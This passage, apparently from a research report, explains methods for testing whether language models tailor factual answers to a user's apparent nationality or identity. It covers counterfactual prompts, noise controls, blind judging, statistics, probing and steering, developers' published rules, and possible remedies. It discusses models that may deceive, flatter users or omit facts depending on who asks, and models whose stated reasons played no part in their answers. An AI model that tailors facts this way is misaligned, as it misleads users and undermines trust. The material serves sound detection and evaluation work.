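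None of these experiments shows all three conditions together for nationality, ethnicity or any other trait. The studies behind the Popov and law-student cases couldn't have, because they examined only the models' answers.

Meeting all three conditions would make a strong case for deception under Carson's definition, but it wouldn't quite prove intention. The model might be copying people in its training text who tell Russians one thing and Ukrainians another. Evidence that training had rewarded the false answer because users believed or liked it would strengthen the case. Park and colleagues' definition requires only that the model regularly cause false beliefs in service of some outcome other than truth, such as user approval.

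Accusing a company of deception requires different evidence from accusing a model. Investigators trying to find out whether Yandex deceived Alice's users would learn more from the filter's rules and the instructions given to staff than from the model's activations.

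## How to test whether a model tailors facts to identity

Two answers to the same question can differ for many reasons besides the user's identity. A good test therefore changes only the user's apparent identity, then compares the effect on the answers with the effect of an irrelevant change. For example, a tester could use this method to check whether a chatbot gives Russian users different facts about disputed inventions and territories.

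### Choosing the questions

The tester needs to know in advance what a good answer contains. For a settled question, such as what the 1943 ruling on radio decided, this is the correct answer. For a disputed question, it is a list of the main claims and the evidence for each, so the tester can identify omissions without relying on taste.

A tester who chooses questions after seeing the answers can easily find an effect by keeping only the questions whose answers differ. Guey and colleagues fixed their selection rule before they collected any data. Each dispute had to involve claimants from at least two countries and have at least one peer-reviewed source. They also balanced the order of the names in questions that offered two candidates, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

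Some questions should get different answers for different users. "Which embassy can replace my lost passport?" depends on the user's nationality, and a model that ignores it has failed. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores such cases separately from those where identity is irrelevant, which also shows whether the model detected the identity cue.

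A test needs many questions about each country. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Historical Truth*, tested five models on 500 events from 45 countries, including the 1979 invasion of Vietnam mentioned earlier. Iran had the highest share of answers that departed from the factual account, at 53%, but that figure came from only one event. Guinea's figure of 38% is much more informative because it came from 50 events.

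### Keeping the task the same

Ortu and colleagues also show that the format of a request can change the accuracy of the answer. They paired a factual account of each event with a documented revisionist one, then asked models to describe the event in 11 formats. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches were the least factual. Fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters were the most factual.

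A tester should keep the format and length of the response the same for every user identity. If one condition asked for a speech and the other for a fact check, the difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of identity. Part of that difference comes from what each format allows. In this experiment, which did not vary the user's nationality, a social media post had to fit into 280 characters, while a textbook chapter could run to 1,000 words. The tester should then repeat the test in a second format, because using only fact checks would probably make a model look better than it is.

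The prompt also shouldn't ask for a national point of view, because such requests, like the "Chinese patriot" prompts described earlier, only test whether models follow instructions. Depending on the model, 11% to 32% of answers to neutral requests departed from the factual account, compared with 81% to 97% when the user asked for the revisionist version.

### Writing counterfactual pairs

A *counterfactual pair* is two prompts that are identical except for one cue. For example, one might begin "I'm a student from Russia" and the other "I'm a student from Italy", each followed by the same question. A third version, "I'm a student", provides a baseline that shows which of the two answers changed.

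Another useful version is "My neighbour is from Russia", which contains the same country name without giving the user's nationality. If it changes the answer as much as "I'm from Russia" does, the word "Russia" is probably causing the change.

The tester should start a new conversation for each prompt, with memory switched off, so that earlier questions don't become cues about the user's identity. The tester should also run each prompt several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

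### Why one cue is not enough

Language, stated nationality, name and dialect each need their own prompt pairs. A question in Russian, a memory entry giving the user's name as Dmitri and an English question with missing articles can all suggest that the user is Russian, but they change the prompt in different ways.

Asking in someone's language isn't a substitute for stating an identity. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared the two in personal advice from eight models across 12 languages. Persona prompts produced more warm and sociable wording, while native-language prompts produced more concrete advice that paid more attention to feelings and relationships. Because the study examined style and advice, it doesn't show that factual claims would differ in the same way.

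The largest comparison of cues is by Tonneau and colleagues, who sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal rights to three models. For each question and each cue, they calculated

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without any cue

For a health question, the average answer is the share of replies that tell the user to see a doctor. The researchers then checked whether two cues shifted the answers to the same questions in the same direction. The correlation would be 1 if the shifts matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated.

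| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Same group, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

Adding a name to the prompt changed the answers in almost the same way whether the name suggested a Black or a White user. Replacing the name with a different kind of cue for the same group made a much bigger difference.

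Noise may explain some of the low figure for dialect. Tonneau and colleagues averaged over 100 names per race in each list, but they had only one dialect version of each question, so the dialect shifts are less precise. They also measured every shift against the same no-cue answer, which tends to raise all the correlations. The gap between 0.98 and 0.66 is still large enough to be a serious warning.

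The choice of cue could even reverse the result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject that the researchers tested, one cue gave Black users clearly higher outcomes than White users, while another gave them clearly lower ones. A tester who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the gap's direction 32.4% of the time. The majority isn't necessarily right, but a finding that depends on the cue shouldn't be reported as how a model treats a group.

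Cues also carry information unrelated to identity. In these prompts, the kind of cue explained 45% of the variation in reading difficulty, and reading difficulty helped predict the answers in all nine combinations.

Weeber and colleagues compared six cues to a user's identity in 10.5 million responses from seven models. They put a name or a stated identity in the system prompt or the user's message, or they added an earlier conversation written by a real person or a language model. The tasks included advice, medical claims, moral judgements and political writing.

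Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between answers under different cues. This is compatible with the results of Tonneau and colleagues, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, not the shifts each cue caused. If a model recommends a doctor for chest pain and home treatment for a mild cold under every cue, its answers will correlate strongly even if the small changes caused by each cue are unrelated.

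They also tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and personal attribute (age, gender or race). Names in the system prompt produced significant differences in one combination, real conversations in nine, and identities stated in the user's message in twenty. Another cue produced exactly the same significant differences as the real conversations in only two of those nine combinations.

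Real conversations are the most natural of the six cues, so this result suggests that testing with names can miss differences that real users would experience, while testing with stated identities can exaggerate them. However, the researchers used only five conversations per group and didn't control their topics, so some of the nine differences may come from what particular chats were about.

Neither study tested nationality, and the exact figures could differ for Russian and Italian users. Tonneau and colleagues sensibly recommend using several realistic cues and reporting a separate result for each rather than one average.

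### Crossing the language of the question and the answer

Most tests change the language of the question and the answer together, because models normally reply in the language of the question. For example, *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked about the Aegean Islands dispute in Turkish and in Greek.

The tester can separate the two effects by testing every combination of question and answer language. The percentages below are invented examples of how often a model might name Popov when asked the radio question.

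| | Answer in Russian | Answer in Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Question in Russian | 84% | 56% |
| Question in Italian | 78% | 50% |

In this example, answering in Russian instead of Italian adds 28 percentage points, while asking in Russian adds only 6. Most of the language effect would then come from the language of the answer, which would be evidence against implicit personalization.

All four prompts should specify the answer's language, even when it matches the question's. Otherwise, only two of them contain the instruction, and its presence becomes an additional cue. The instruction's own language can also matter. *LinguaMap* (2026) includes prompts that give the instruction in one language and the question in another, and checks whether models reply in the intended language.

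In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, models often wrote out their reasoning in English even when the prompt was in another language. If a model does this with a Russian question, its answer may depend less on Russian texts than the tester assumes.

Translation can also introduce differences. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* used Microsoft's Azure service for most languages but Google Translate for Ukrainian because of a technical problem. A native speaker should check that the translated questions ask the same thing, especially where place names or words such as "annexation" imply a position.

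### Measuring the noise floor

Even a harmless change to a prompt can alter a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when the researchers swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only reworded one sentence, a statistically indistinguishable result. Without the second test, the first could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias.

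The rewording used as a control has to change about as much text as the identity cue does. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, rewording 5% of the text changed about 6% of the answers, and rewording 60% changed about 14%. A tester who compared adding the two words "from Russia" with rewriting the whole question would overestimate how many answers change from rewording alone, and could miss a real effect of the cue.

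Repeating the same prompt isn't a good enough baseline, because it measures the randomness in a model's replies but not the model's sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of change to a prompt, such as removing the patient's gender or adding expressive language, on three medical decisions and two models. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the change had more effect than repeating the prompt did. Twelve of those 14 results disappeared when the researchers used matched rewordings as the baseline.

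Even a small rewording can alter the meaning, which raises the noise floor and hides small effects. These medical tests also used only 100 cases, so failing to find an effect of gender doesn't prove there was none.

Two further checks show whether the test works. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, which changed 87% of the answers from one model and 96% from the other. As a negative control, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question, and almost none of the answers changed. The embassy question could serve as a positive control for nationality. The invention of MRI, whose main claimants are all linked to English, could serve as a negative control for language, as it did for Guey and colleagues.

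The noise floor should also be measured on the same kind of question as the test. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) collected repeated answers in several languages, converted them to a standard English form and measured how far apart they were. The average distance between languages was 0.13 for capital cities and about 0.40 for people's occupations and cities of origin. A noise floor measured on capital cities would be too low for a test about inventors' biographies.

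### Hiding the user's identity from the judge

Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which user received them. *Poli-Bias* kept the line about the student's nationality from its judge model for this reason. An answer may still reveal the user's identity, for example by opening with "As a Russian, you may know", so the tester should remove such phrases before scoring. If the answers are in several languages, translating them all into English hides the original language. But a translator may turn "special military operation" into "invasion" and erase the difference the tester is looking for, so a bilingual reader should check a sample of the translations.

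The measured rate of factual errors can depend heavily on which model judges the answers. Ortu and colleagues had three judge models compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini with the factual accounts. The judges marked 8%, 17% and 28% of the answers as departing from the facts. All three ranked the same model best and the same model worst of the five tested, so comparisons made by one judge are more reliable than its percentages. Five people scored a sample of 30 answers, and the judges' majority verdict matched the people's majority about 86% of the time.

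The scoring instructions need to cover omissions as well as false claims, because a judge that looked only for reversed claims would miss nearly all departures from the factual account. When answers departed from that account, models endorsed the revisionist version outright in only 0.8% to 4.2% of cases. Far more often, they softened or left out the worst facts, or presented both accounts as equally valid.

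### Scoring amount and direction separately

The amount of change shows how different two sets of answers are. When a tester can see the probability of each possible answer, a common measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If P and Q are the probabilities under the two prompts and M is their average, it is

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

The divergence is 0 when the two prompts produce identical answer probabilities and 1 when they never lead to the same answer. Suppose a model's probability of answering "Yes" falls from 95% with one prompt to 85% with the other. The most likely answer is still "Yes", so counting changed answers would miss the shift, but the divergence is about 0.02. Companies often don't reveal these probabilities for their commercial models, so testers often have to estimate them by running each prompt many times.

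Divergence can't show whether the answers moved toward Russia's account or away from it. For that, the tester needs a score with a sign. Yang and colleagues use a simple regression:

change in the answer = β × d + random variation

Here d is +1 for a change in one direction, such as making the user Russian, and −1 for the opposite, such as making the user Ukrainian. The estimate of β is the average effect of that change on the model's answer.

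They tried this on short biographies by asking models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender changed Qwen3-32B's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording the biography did, so the model looked almost unbiased. But making the person female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This usually didn't change the answer, because in most cases one answer was already much more probable than the other.

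### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester chooses 200 separate disputes in which Russia's account differs from a rival one and asks a model about each in three ways. The first prompt begins "I'm a student", the second "I'm a student from Russia" and the third "I'm a student right now". The third is a harmless rewording that adds as many words as the second. A judge who can't see these openings compares the second and third answers with the first.

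| Compared with "I'm a student" | "from Russia" | "right now" |
|---|---|---|
| Factual content changed | 60 | 44 |
| Changed toward Russia's account | 39 | 21 |
| Changed away from it | 15 | 20 |
| Changed with no clear direction | 6 | 3 |

The raw difference is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The noise floor is 44 out of 200, or 22%. Subtracting the noise floor leaves 8 percentage points that the rewording doesn't explain.

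To see how precise this is, the tester looks at which questions changed. Suppose 24 changed in both cases, 36 changed only for the Russian student and 20 changed only with the rewording. The standard error is

√(36 + 20 − 16²/200) / 200 ≈ 3.7 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or roughly 1 to 15 points. The effect could be trivial or quite large.

The direction score, calculated like the index in *Poli-Bias*, is

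(39 − 15) / 200 = 0.12

The score's standard error is √(39 + 15 − 24²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.036, which gives an interval from 0.05 to 0.19. The same score for the rewording is (21 − 20) / 200 = 0.005, close to zero, as it should be.

A tester who does this for ten nationalities, with an amount score and a direction score for each, runs 20 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each result has to meet a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

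The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect. For the amount of change, it is about 0.03, which is above the significance threshold, so the tester can't claim that mentioning Russia changes more answers than a harmless rewording does. The p-value for the direction of change is about 0.001, which is below the threshold, and the changes lean toward Russia's account by a net 24 questions out of 200.

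The Bonferroni correction is strict and can miss real effects when there are many tests. Neplenbroek and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results rather than the chance of any false alarm at all. With this correction, the 0.03 result would count as significant only if many of the other tests also had low p-values.

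These calculations treat the 200 questions as independent. If the questions were instead ten phrasings of each of 20 disputes, they would contain much less information, and the true intervals would probably be wider. The same problem arises when one person contributes several conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues dealt with it by averaging the answers for each person before comparing groups.

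### From a changed answer to an inferred identity

A direction score of 0.12 would show that the words "from Russia" moved the answers. It wouldn't show that a model can infer a user's nationality from weaker cues and then act on it. Jin and colleagues set out to test for this kind of implicit personalization with a causal model, which is a diagram of what affects what. Theirs has two paths from the text of a question to the answer:

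- text → meaning of the question → answer
- text → inferred background of the user → answer

Implicit personalization occurs if the second path has an effect. In symbols, there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

Y is the answer and B is the background the model infers. "Do" means the researcher sets B directly without changing the question's meaning. If changing B in this way changes the probabilities of the possible answers, the inferred background affects the answer.

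Since researchers can't set B directly, Jin and colleagues propose an *indirect intervention*:

1. Choose two backgrounds, such as American and British.
2. Take a question written in the style of the first.
3. Rewrite it in the style of the second, keeping the meaning the same.
4. Collect the model's answers to both versions.
5. Repeat this for many questions and test whether the paired answers differ.

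For numerical answers, the test randomly flips the signs of the differences between paired answers thousands of times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. For written answers, it checks whether the typical similarity between paired answers falls below a preset threshold.

The first case study used 1,650 questions whose answers could differ between Americans and Britons. The researchers mixed in words from 203 pairs such as "color" and "colour", then swapped the spelling or vocabulary. All seven models met the test's criterion for implicit personalization, with average similarities of 0.83 to 0.85 out of 1 between answers to the two versions. But the researchers compared these scores with a preset threshold, not with scores for harmlessly reworded questions, so some or all of the difference could be ordinary variation.

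In the second study, models wrote essays from 518 prompts in standard American English, African American English and the English of second-language learners, and an automated system graded the essays. By the researchers' own test, six of the seven models gave essays of different quality to different groups. The test counted a model if any of three comparisons passed a significance threshold of 0.017, which was set to correct for making three comparisons. The researchers nevertheless concluded that only Alpaca, a small early model, treated groups differently. Some models wrote better essays for prompts in standard American English and others for prompts in African American English, so the results don't show a general tendency to write worse essays for one group.

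The third is the experiment described earlier in which a user states a true or false belief before asking about something else. A false belief reduced the accuracy of seven of the eight models by 2.6 to 9.5 percentage points. Here, too, the prompts differed in more than the belief, since those with a false belief averaged 26 words and those with a true one averaged 15. A false statement could also lead to a false answer through word associations, without the model inferring anything about the user.

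That last problem affects the whole method because the diagram has no arrow from a question's wording straight to the answer. As long as the meaning stays the same, the method counts every difference in the answers as an effect of the inferred background. Yang and colleagues' results show that wording alone often affects the answer. Jin and colleagues do point out an error in the other direction, which is that the test will underestimate the effect if a model infers a different background from the one the researchers intended.

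The indirect intervention is still a good way to generate counterfactual pairs. With matched rewordings as a baseline, researchers could use it to show that a writing style affects the model's answers more than ordinary rewording does. To find out whether that effect comes from an inferred identity, they have to examine the model's internals.

### Using probes and steering to test the cause

A linear probe can show whether a cue changes the user model, and steering can show whether that change affects the answer. Both require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have for open models but generally not for commercial ones such as ChatGPT.

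The first step is to train a probe for "Russian user" on one kind of cue, such as stated nationality, and test it on others, such as names or English with missing articles. If the probe works only on the kind of cue it was trained on, it may have learned to detect the word "Russia". If it works on all of them, the model probably represents something the cues share.

Next, the researchers check whether the answers change more when the probe gives a higher score. Tonneau and colleagues did a simpler version of this by asking models to guess the user's race. In GPT-5.2, recommended salaries differed by $1,239 depending on the race the model guessed, compared with $238 depending on the race the cue was meant to signal. This suggests that the model's inference may affect its recommendations, but something else in the prompt could have influenced both the guess and the salary.

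Steering gives stronger evidence. Researchers can keep the cue in the prompt but remove the "Russian user" direction from the activations. If, again with invented numbers, a Russian name raises mentions of Popov by 20 percentage points before the removal and by only 5 after it, then 15 of the 20 points depended on that direction. Researchers can also add the direction to a prompt with no cue and check whether Popov appears more often.

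These results need controls too. Removing a random direction of the same size shows how much damage any intervention would do. Another control is to remove a direction for "this text is about Russia", learned from articles with no user in them. If that works as well as removing the nationality direction, the model may be responding to the topic rather than the user's nationality. Researchers should also check that steering doesn't change answers where nationality is irrelevant, such as the boiling point of water.

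Finding no effect would be less informative, because the model may store the user's nationality in several places, and removing one direction would leave the rest intact.

### What each shortcut gets wrong

A full test takes so much work that most testers will have to leave something out. They should drop matched rewordings and a second kind of cue last, because many results changed when researchers added them.

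| Shortcut | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Asking each question once | Random variation looks like tailoring | An effect that appears only in some replies goes unseen |
| Using no rewordings, or badly matched ones | Sensitivity to wording looks like a response to identity | A rewording that changes more text than the cue hides a real effect |
| Using one cue | The cue's topic or style looks like an effect of identity | The model misses a weak cue and seems to treat everyone alike |
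| Changing only the language | Differences between Russian and Italian texts look like inference about the user | A model that adapts to stated nationality but not to language seems consistent |
| Letting the judge see the user's identity | The judge expects favouritism and finds it | The judge accepts a slanted answer as suitable for that user |
| Forcing a yes/no answer | A slight lean becomes a complete reversal | Omissions and loaded wording disappear |
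| Counting only how many answers change | Unstable answers look like favouritism | A small, steady push rarely changes an answer and goes unseen |
| Reporting only the average direction | A few extreme questions look like a general slant | Shifts in opposite directions cancel out |
| Testing many groups without a correction | About one comparison in 20 is significant by chance | None, though a very strict correction can hide real effects |
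| Asking the model whether identity mattered | The model gives a reason that played no part in its answer | The model denies an influence that its answers show |

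## What developers' rules require and what reduces the effect

A developer that finds its model giving Russian and Italian users different facts has to decide which differences to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published relevant rules, which are fairly clear about settled facts but much less clear about which true facts a model may leave out for which users.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) covers honesty, objectivity, sycophancy and fairness, with examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the spec.

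The company has updated the document at least twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mainly added principles for teenage users. The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises, among other changes. The question "Why did Ukraine stage the Bucha massacre?" has a false premise of this kind.

Each rule in the October 2025 version has a level of authority. *Root* rules apply in every conversation. *User-level* rules apply unless someone explicitly overrides them. *Guidelines* are weaker, because contextual cues or the user's history can be enough to override them.

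The rules on lying, sycophancy and objectivity are all user-level, so a user can ask for Russia's side of a dispute and get it. But the model should not take that side unasked just because a memory entry contains a Russian name. OpenAI states that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, personalization and localization should never override any rule ranked above a guideline.

The one exception, which could be large, is legal compliance. Yandex's position in Russia suggests that a company can't always both obey the law and give a true answer. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, but the promise still allows those changes.

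### What those rules settle

Under OpenAI's rules, rewording a question that has an objective answer shouldn't change the facts a model gives. It's debatable whether switching from English to Russian counts as a change of phrasing, but this hardly matters for settled facts, because another rule requires factual claims to be correct. A model that told Russian speakers the Bucha massacre was staged would break that rule regardless of what it told other users.

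The fairness rule is a root rule that covers help with decisions and requires the same standards in similar situations. In its main example, a user asks the model to grade a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by a student called Mike, then the same proof by a student called Maria, and both should get the same score. By that logic, a model shouldn't judge a bombing less harshly because the law student asking about it comes from the attacking country.

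OpenAI also rejects evasive answers. When a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the 1989 protests and massacre and mention that China censors the subject. OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation, along with a pleasant history of the square that omits the massacre, even if every sentence in it is true.

### What those rules leave open

The omission of Popov is harder to judge. OpenAI counts an omission as a lie when a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. Nothing suggests that models leave Popov out deliberately. The objectivity rule is more useful here. Under it, models should describe significant views and give them attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". But Popov's claim is widely accepted in Russia and little known elsewhere, so how much attention it should get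 depends on whose acceptance counts.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the correct answer depends on the audience. A user who has said they are in the United States asks whether Black lives matter, and then asks, "Don't all lives matter?" The model should agree and add that people who reject the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase "all lives matter." When a user asks in Korean whether all lives matter, the model should simply say yes.

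Neither user reads anything false, but the American gets a fact that the Korean speaker doesn't. OpenAI's reason is that the note is relevant only in an American context. That is sensible for a political slogan, and a user in Seoul loses very little. It would be a poor reason to leave Popov out of an answer to an Italian. The example also changes the language, stated location and previous question together, so it gives little guidance on how to answer a Korean speaker in Chicago.

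Companies that build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom and can tell the model to argue from one point of view, such as opposition to affirmative action. OpenAI accepts that the end user may not know about this instruction. A broadcaster could presumably have its chatbot defend its own country's position in a border dispute, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception.

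A model also shouldn't quietly follow a hidden instruction if doing so would mislead the user, unless the instruction is explicitly confidential. For example, if a company allows only metric units and the user asks for miles, the model should say that it can't use them. This rule wouldn't help a Russian user asking about radio, since the extra mentions of Popov probably come from training text rather than an instruction.

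### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which it calls the "foundational document" for Claude's character. The constitution explains the values the company wants Claude to have and advises on trade-offs, such as between honesty and compassion.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (13 November 2025) sets more specific aims for political subjects. Under these aims, Claude should give accurate and comprehensive answers on any topic, and several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The first aim would require Claude to give everyone the same answer about Bucha, and the second would require it to include the main rival claimants to the invention of radio. Companies that use Claude in their own products don't have to follow these aims.

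Claude should also prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones "where possible". This is hard when the dispute is partly about which words to use. "Special military operation" sounds milder than "invasion", but it is the Russian government's term and hides what happened.

Anthropic pursues these aims partly through the system prompt, which it has found can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. It also rewards Claude during training for answers that fit a set of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic's example traits don't include an equivalent for countries, such as answering so that nobody could tell which country's history Claude prefers.

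### What the companies' own tests vary

OpenAI published a test of political bias, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), on 9 October, about a month before Anthropic published one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 500 questions on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics |
| What changes | The question's political slant and how emotionally charged it is | The political side from which the request comes |
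| What the judge looks for | Five forms of bias, including one-sided coverage and refusals | Equally good help for both sides, mention of opposing views, and refusals |
| Judge model | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main setting | American English | Current American politics |

Neither test varies the user's nationality. Anthropic states that it did not assess international politics. OpenAI started with American English and reports early signs that the main forms of bias are consistent across regions, but it gives no figures. Even if the forms are consistent, users in two countries could still get different facts. For example, one-sided coverage might be the main form of bias in both Russia and Italy, but users in each country could get a different side.

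In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The set-ups differed because only Claude, Grok and Llama had system prompts. Anthropic used its own model as the judge, though GPT-5's even-handedness ratings matched the judge's for 92% of a sample. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

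OpenAI scored bias from 0 to 1. Its older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased. The test also leaves out web search, which NewsGuard considers a partial cause of the extra false claims in Mandarin.

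A model should help equally well with essays for and against higher taxes, but even-handedness would be the wrong goal for some national disputes. A model that argued equally well that Russian forces committed the Bucha massacre and that Ukraine staged it would score well on even-handedness while helping to spread a falsehood. Even-handedness tests for national history would need separate standards for settled facts and for disputes over who deserves credit.

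In March 2026, OpenAI followed up with a broader set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) present in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. The Model Spec covers honesty and factuality as well as politics. Asking a model the same factual question once as a Russian user and once as an Italian user would directly test whether it follows the rule that localization mustn't override honesty.

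### Telling a model to be unbiased

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for neutrality. In a June 2025 study of two countries' accounts of historical events, Salnikov and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt: "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes". In another version, they left that sentence out but named the country behind each account, which the original prompt hadn't done.

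The table shows how often each model chose the American account in disputes between the United States and China. The models could also choose the Chinese account, both or neither.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutrality sentence added | Countries named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 83% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 24% | 38% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russian) | 71% | 67% | 14% |

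The neutrality sentence made little difference, and not always in the same direction. Each model judged only 14 American–Chinese events, three times each, so every percentage is a share of 42 answers. The sentence changed the American total by one answer for GPT-4o mini and by two for each of the other models. Differences that small could easily be chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

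Naming the countries sometimes had a much larger effect. GigaChat chose the American account 6 times instead of 30, and mostly answered that both accounts were equally correct. But in disputes between Britain and the United States, naming the countries made GPT-4o mini choose the American account more often (91%, up from 76%). In the same disputes, Qwen called both accounts equally correct 73% of the time instead of 9%. A developer who labelled every account by country would therefore make some models more cautious and others more partisan.

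In another version, the researchers attached the wrong country to each account. Llama then rejected both accounts in 76% of the American–Chinese disputes, and Qwen did so in 67%. The models may have detected the mismatch or just been confused by it. Either way, the country names affected the verdicts even though the accounts were the same.

It's also unclear which of these changes are improvements. The study has no independent record of which account is more accurate, so a model that often chooses the American one could be biased or right. Calling both accounts equally correct is an improvement only if they are. The experiment didn't mention the user's nationality, so it tests a model's general slant, not whether the model tailors its answer to the user.

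### Remedies with larger effects

A more specific instruction worked better in the earlier study of disputed territories, where starting the prompt with "As a UN peacekeeper" more than halved GPT-4's gap between languages. The results don't contradict each other, because that study measured consistency between languages and the other measured which account a model favoured. The peacekeeper instruction also implies a recognisable way of talking about borders, whereas "unbiased" doesn't specify what to change.

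Retrieving documents can also make answers agree across languages, as English documents did for GPT-4o on the Spratly Islands. But the Chinese speaker then got Vietnam's claim instead of China's. Documents in several languages could give a fuller picture if the system chose them well, but a search that returned mostly state media that is free to read would introduce the slant the developer was trying to remove.

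Having GPT-4o weigh arguments from the documents worked better than ordinary retrieval. Adding English names to a question helps when the model has learned the fact but fails to connect it with a name in another script. The added names can't settle a dispute when the model has learned both accounts and tends to give a different one in each language.

Another option is to ask for the rival accounts directly. Guey and colleagues' results offer some support, because answers were less likely to give a single name as settled fact when the question offered two candidates. But those questions supplied the names, and a standing instruction to "mention the main rival claimants" would not. A model that doesn't connect Popov with the question when asked in Italian might still leave him out.

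Further training can also shift a model's answers, as the experiment with Chinese state media showed. A developer could use it to reward matching answers across languages. But if the other answers usually had to match the English one, training would spread the English account's omissions to every other language.

### Telling users

A developer could also leave the model's answers alone and tell users that answers may differ. For the radio question, the model could add, "Answers to this question often vary by language, and Russian sources usually credit Popov." The second half is more useful because it gives an Italian reader a name to look up. A general warning under every answer would be easier to write, but people would probably soon stop reading it.

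A dashboard showing what the model has inferred about the user wouldn't fill this gap, because the dashboard could be blank or correct while the model's answer still followed Russian texts.

### When identity should matter

Removing every trace of the user's identity would make some answers worse. When OpenAI introduced the first Model Spec in 2024, it noted that whether something is legal can depend on where the user and the developer are. A tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give, for example, needs an answer based on the law of the country where they rent.

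Emergencies are a more serious case. In OpenAI's example, a user in the United States mentions suicide and the model gives the number of an American crisis line, 988. That number may be useless in Poland or Kenya, so OpenAI asks for crisis resources that suit the user's location where possible.

Models can also use location too little. When researchers used the languages of other countries to ask about childhood vaccines, models mostly gave the American schedule. Deleting location information would make that error harder to fix. It also wouldn't make the answers neutral, since a model with no information about the user still has to default to some country's customs.

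A more careful remedy would have the model use the user's country to choose a law, a phone number or a unit of measurement, but ignore it when describing what happened in Bucha or choosing which inventors to mention. OpenAI's rules already lean towards this approach. It is difficult to apply because the question itself can reveal who is asking. Even if a developer deletes a memory entry that says "lives in Moscow", the model may still infer the user's nationality from a question written in Russian.

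### Inferred ethnicity in European law

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Article 9 doesn't list nationality, although nationality can sometimes reveal ethnic origin.

The protection also covers information that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that put declarations of private interests online. It held that the special protection applied because a declaration naming someone's partner could reveal that person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the prohibition doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

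If a chatbot guessed from a user's name and dialect that the user was Kurdish and saved the guess to its memory, the company would therefore probably need explicit consent or another exception, even if the guess was wrong. It's less clear how these rulings apply to a guess that exists only in the model's activations while it writes an answer and that nobody reads.
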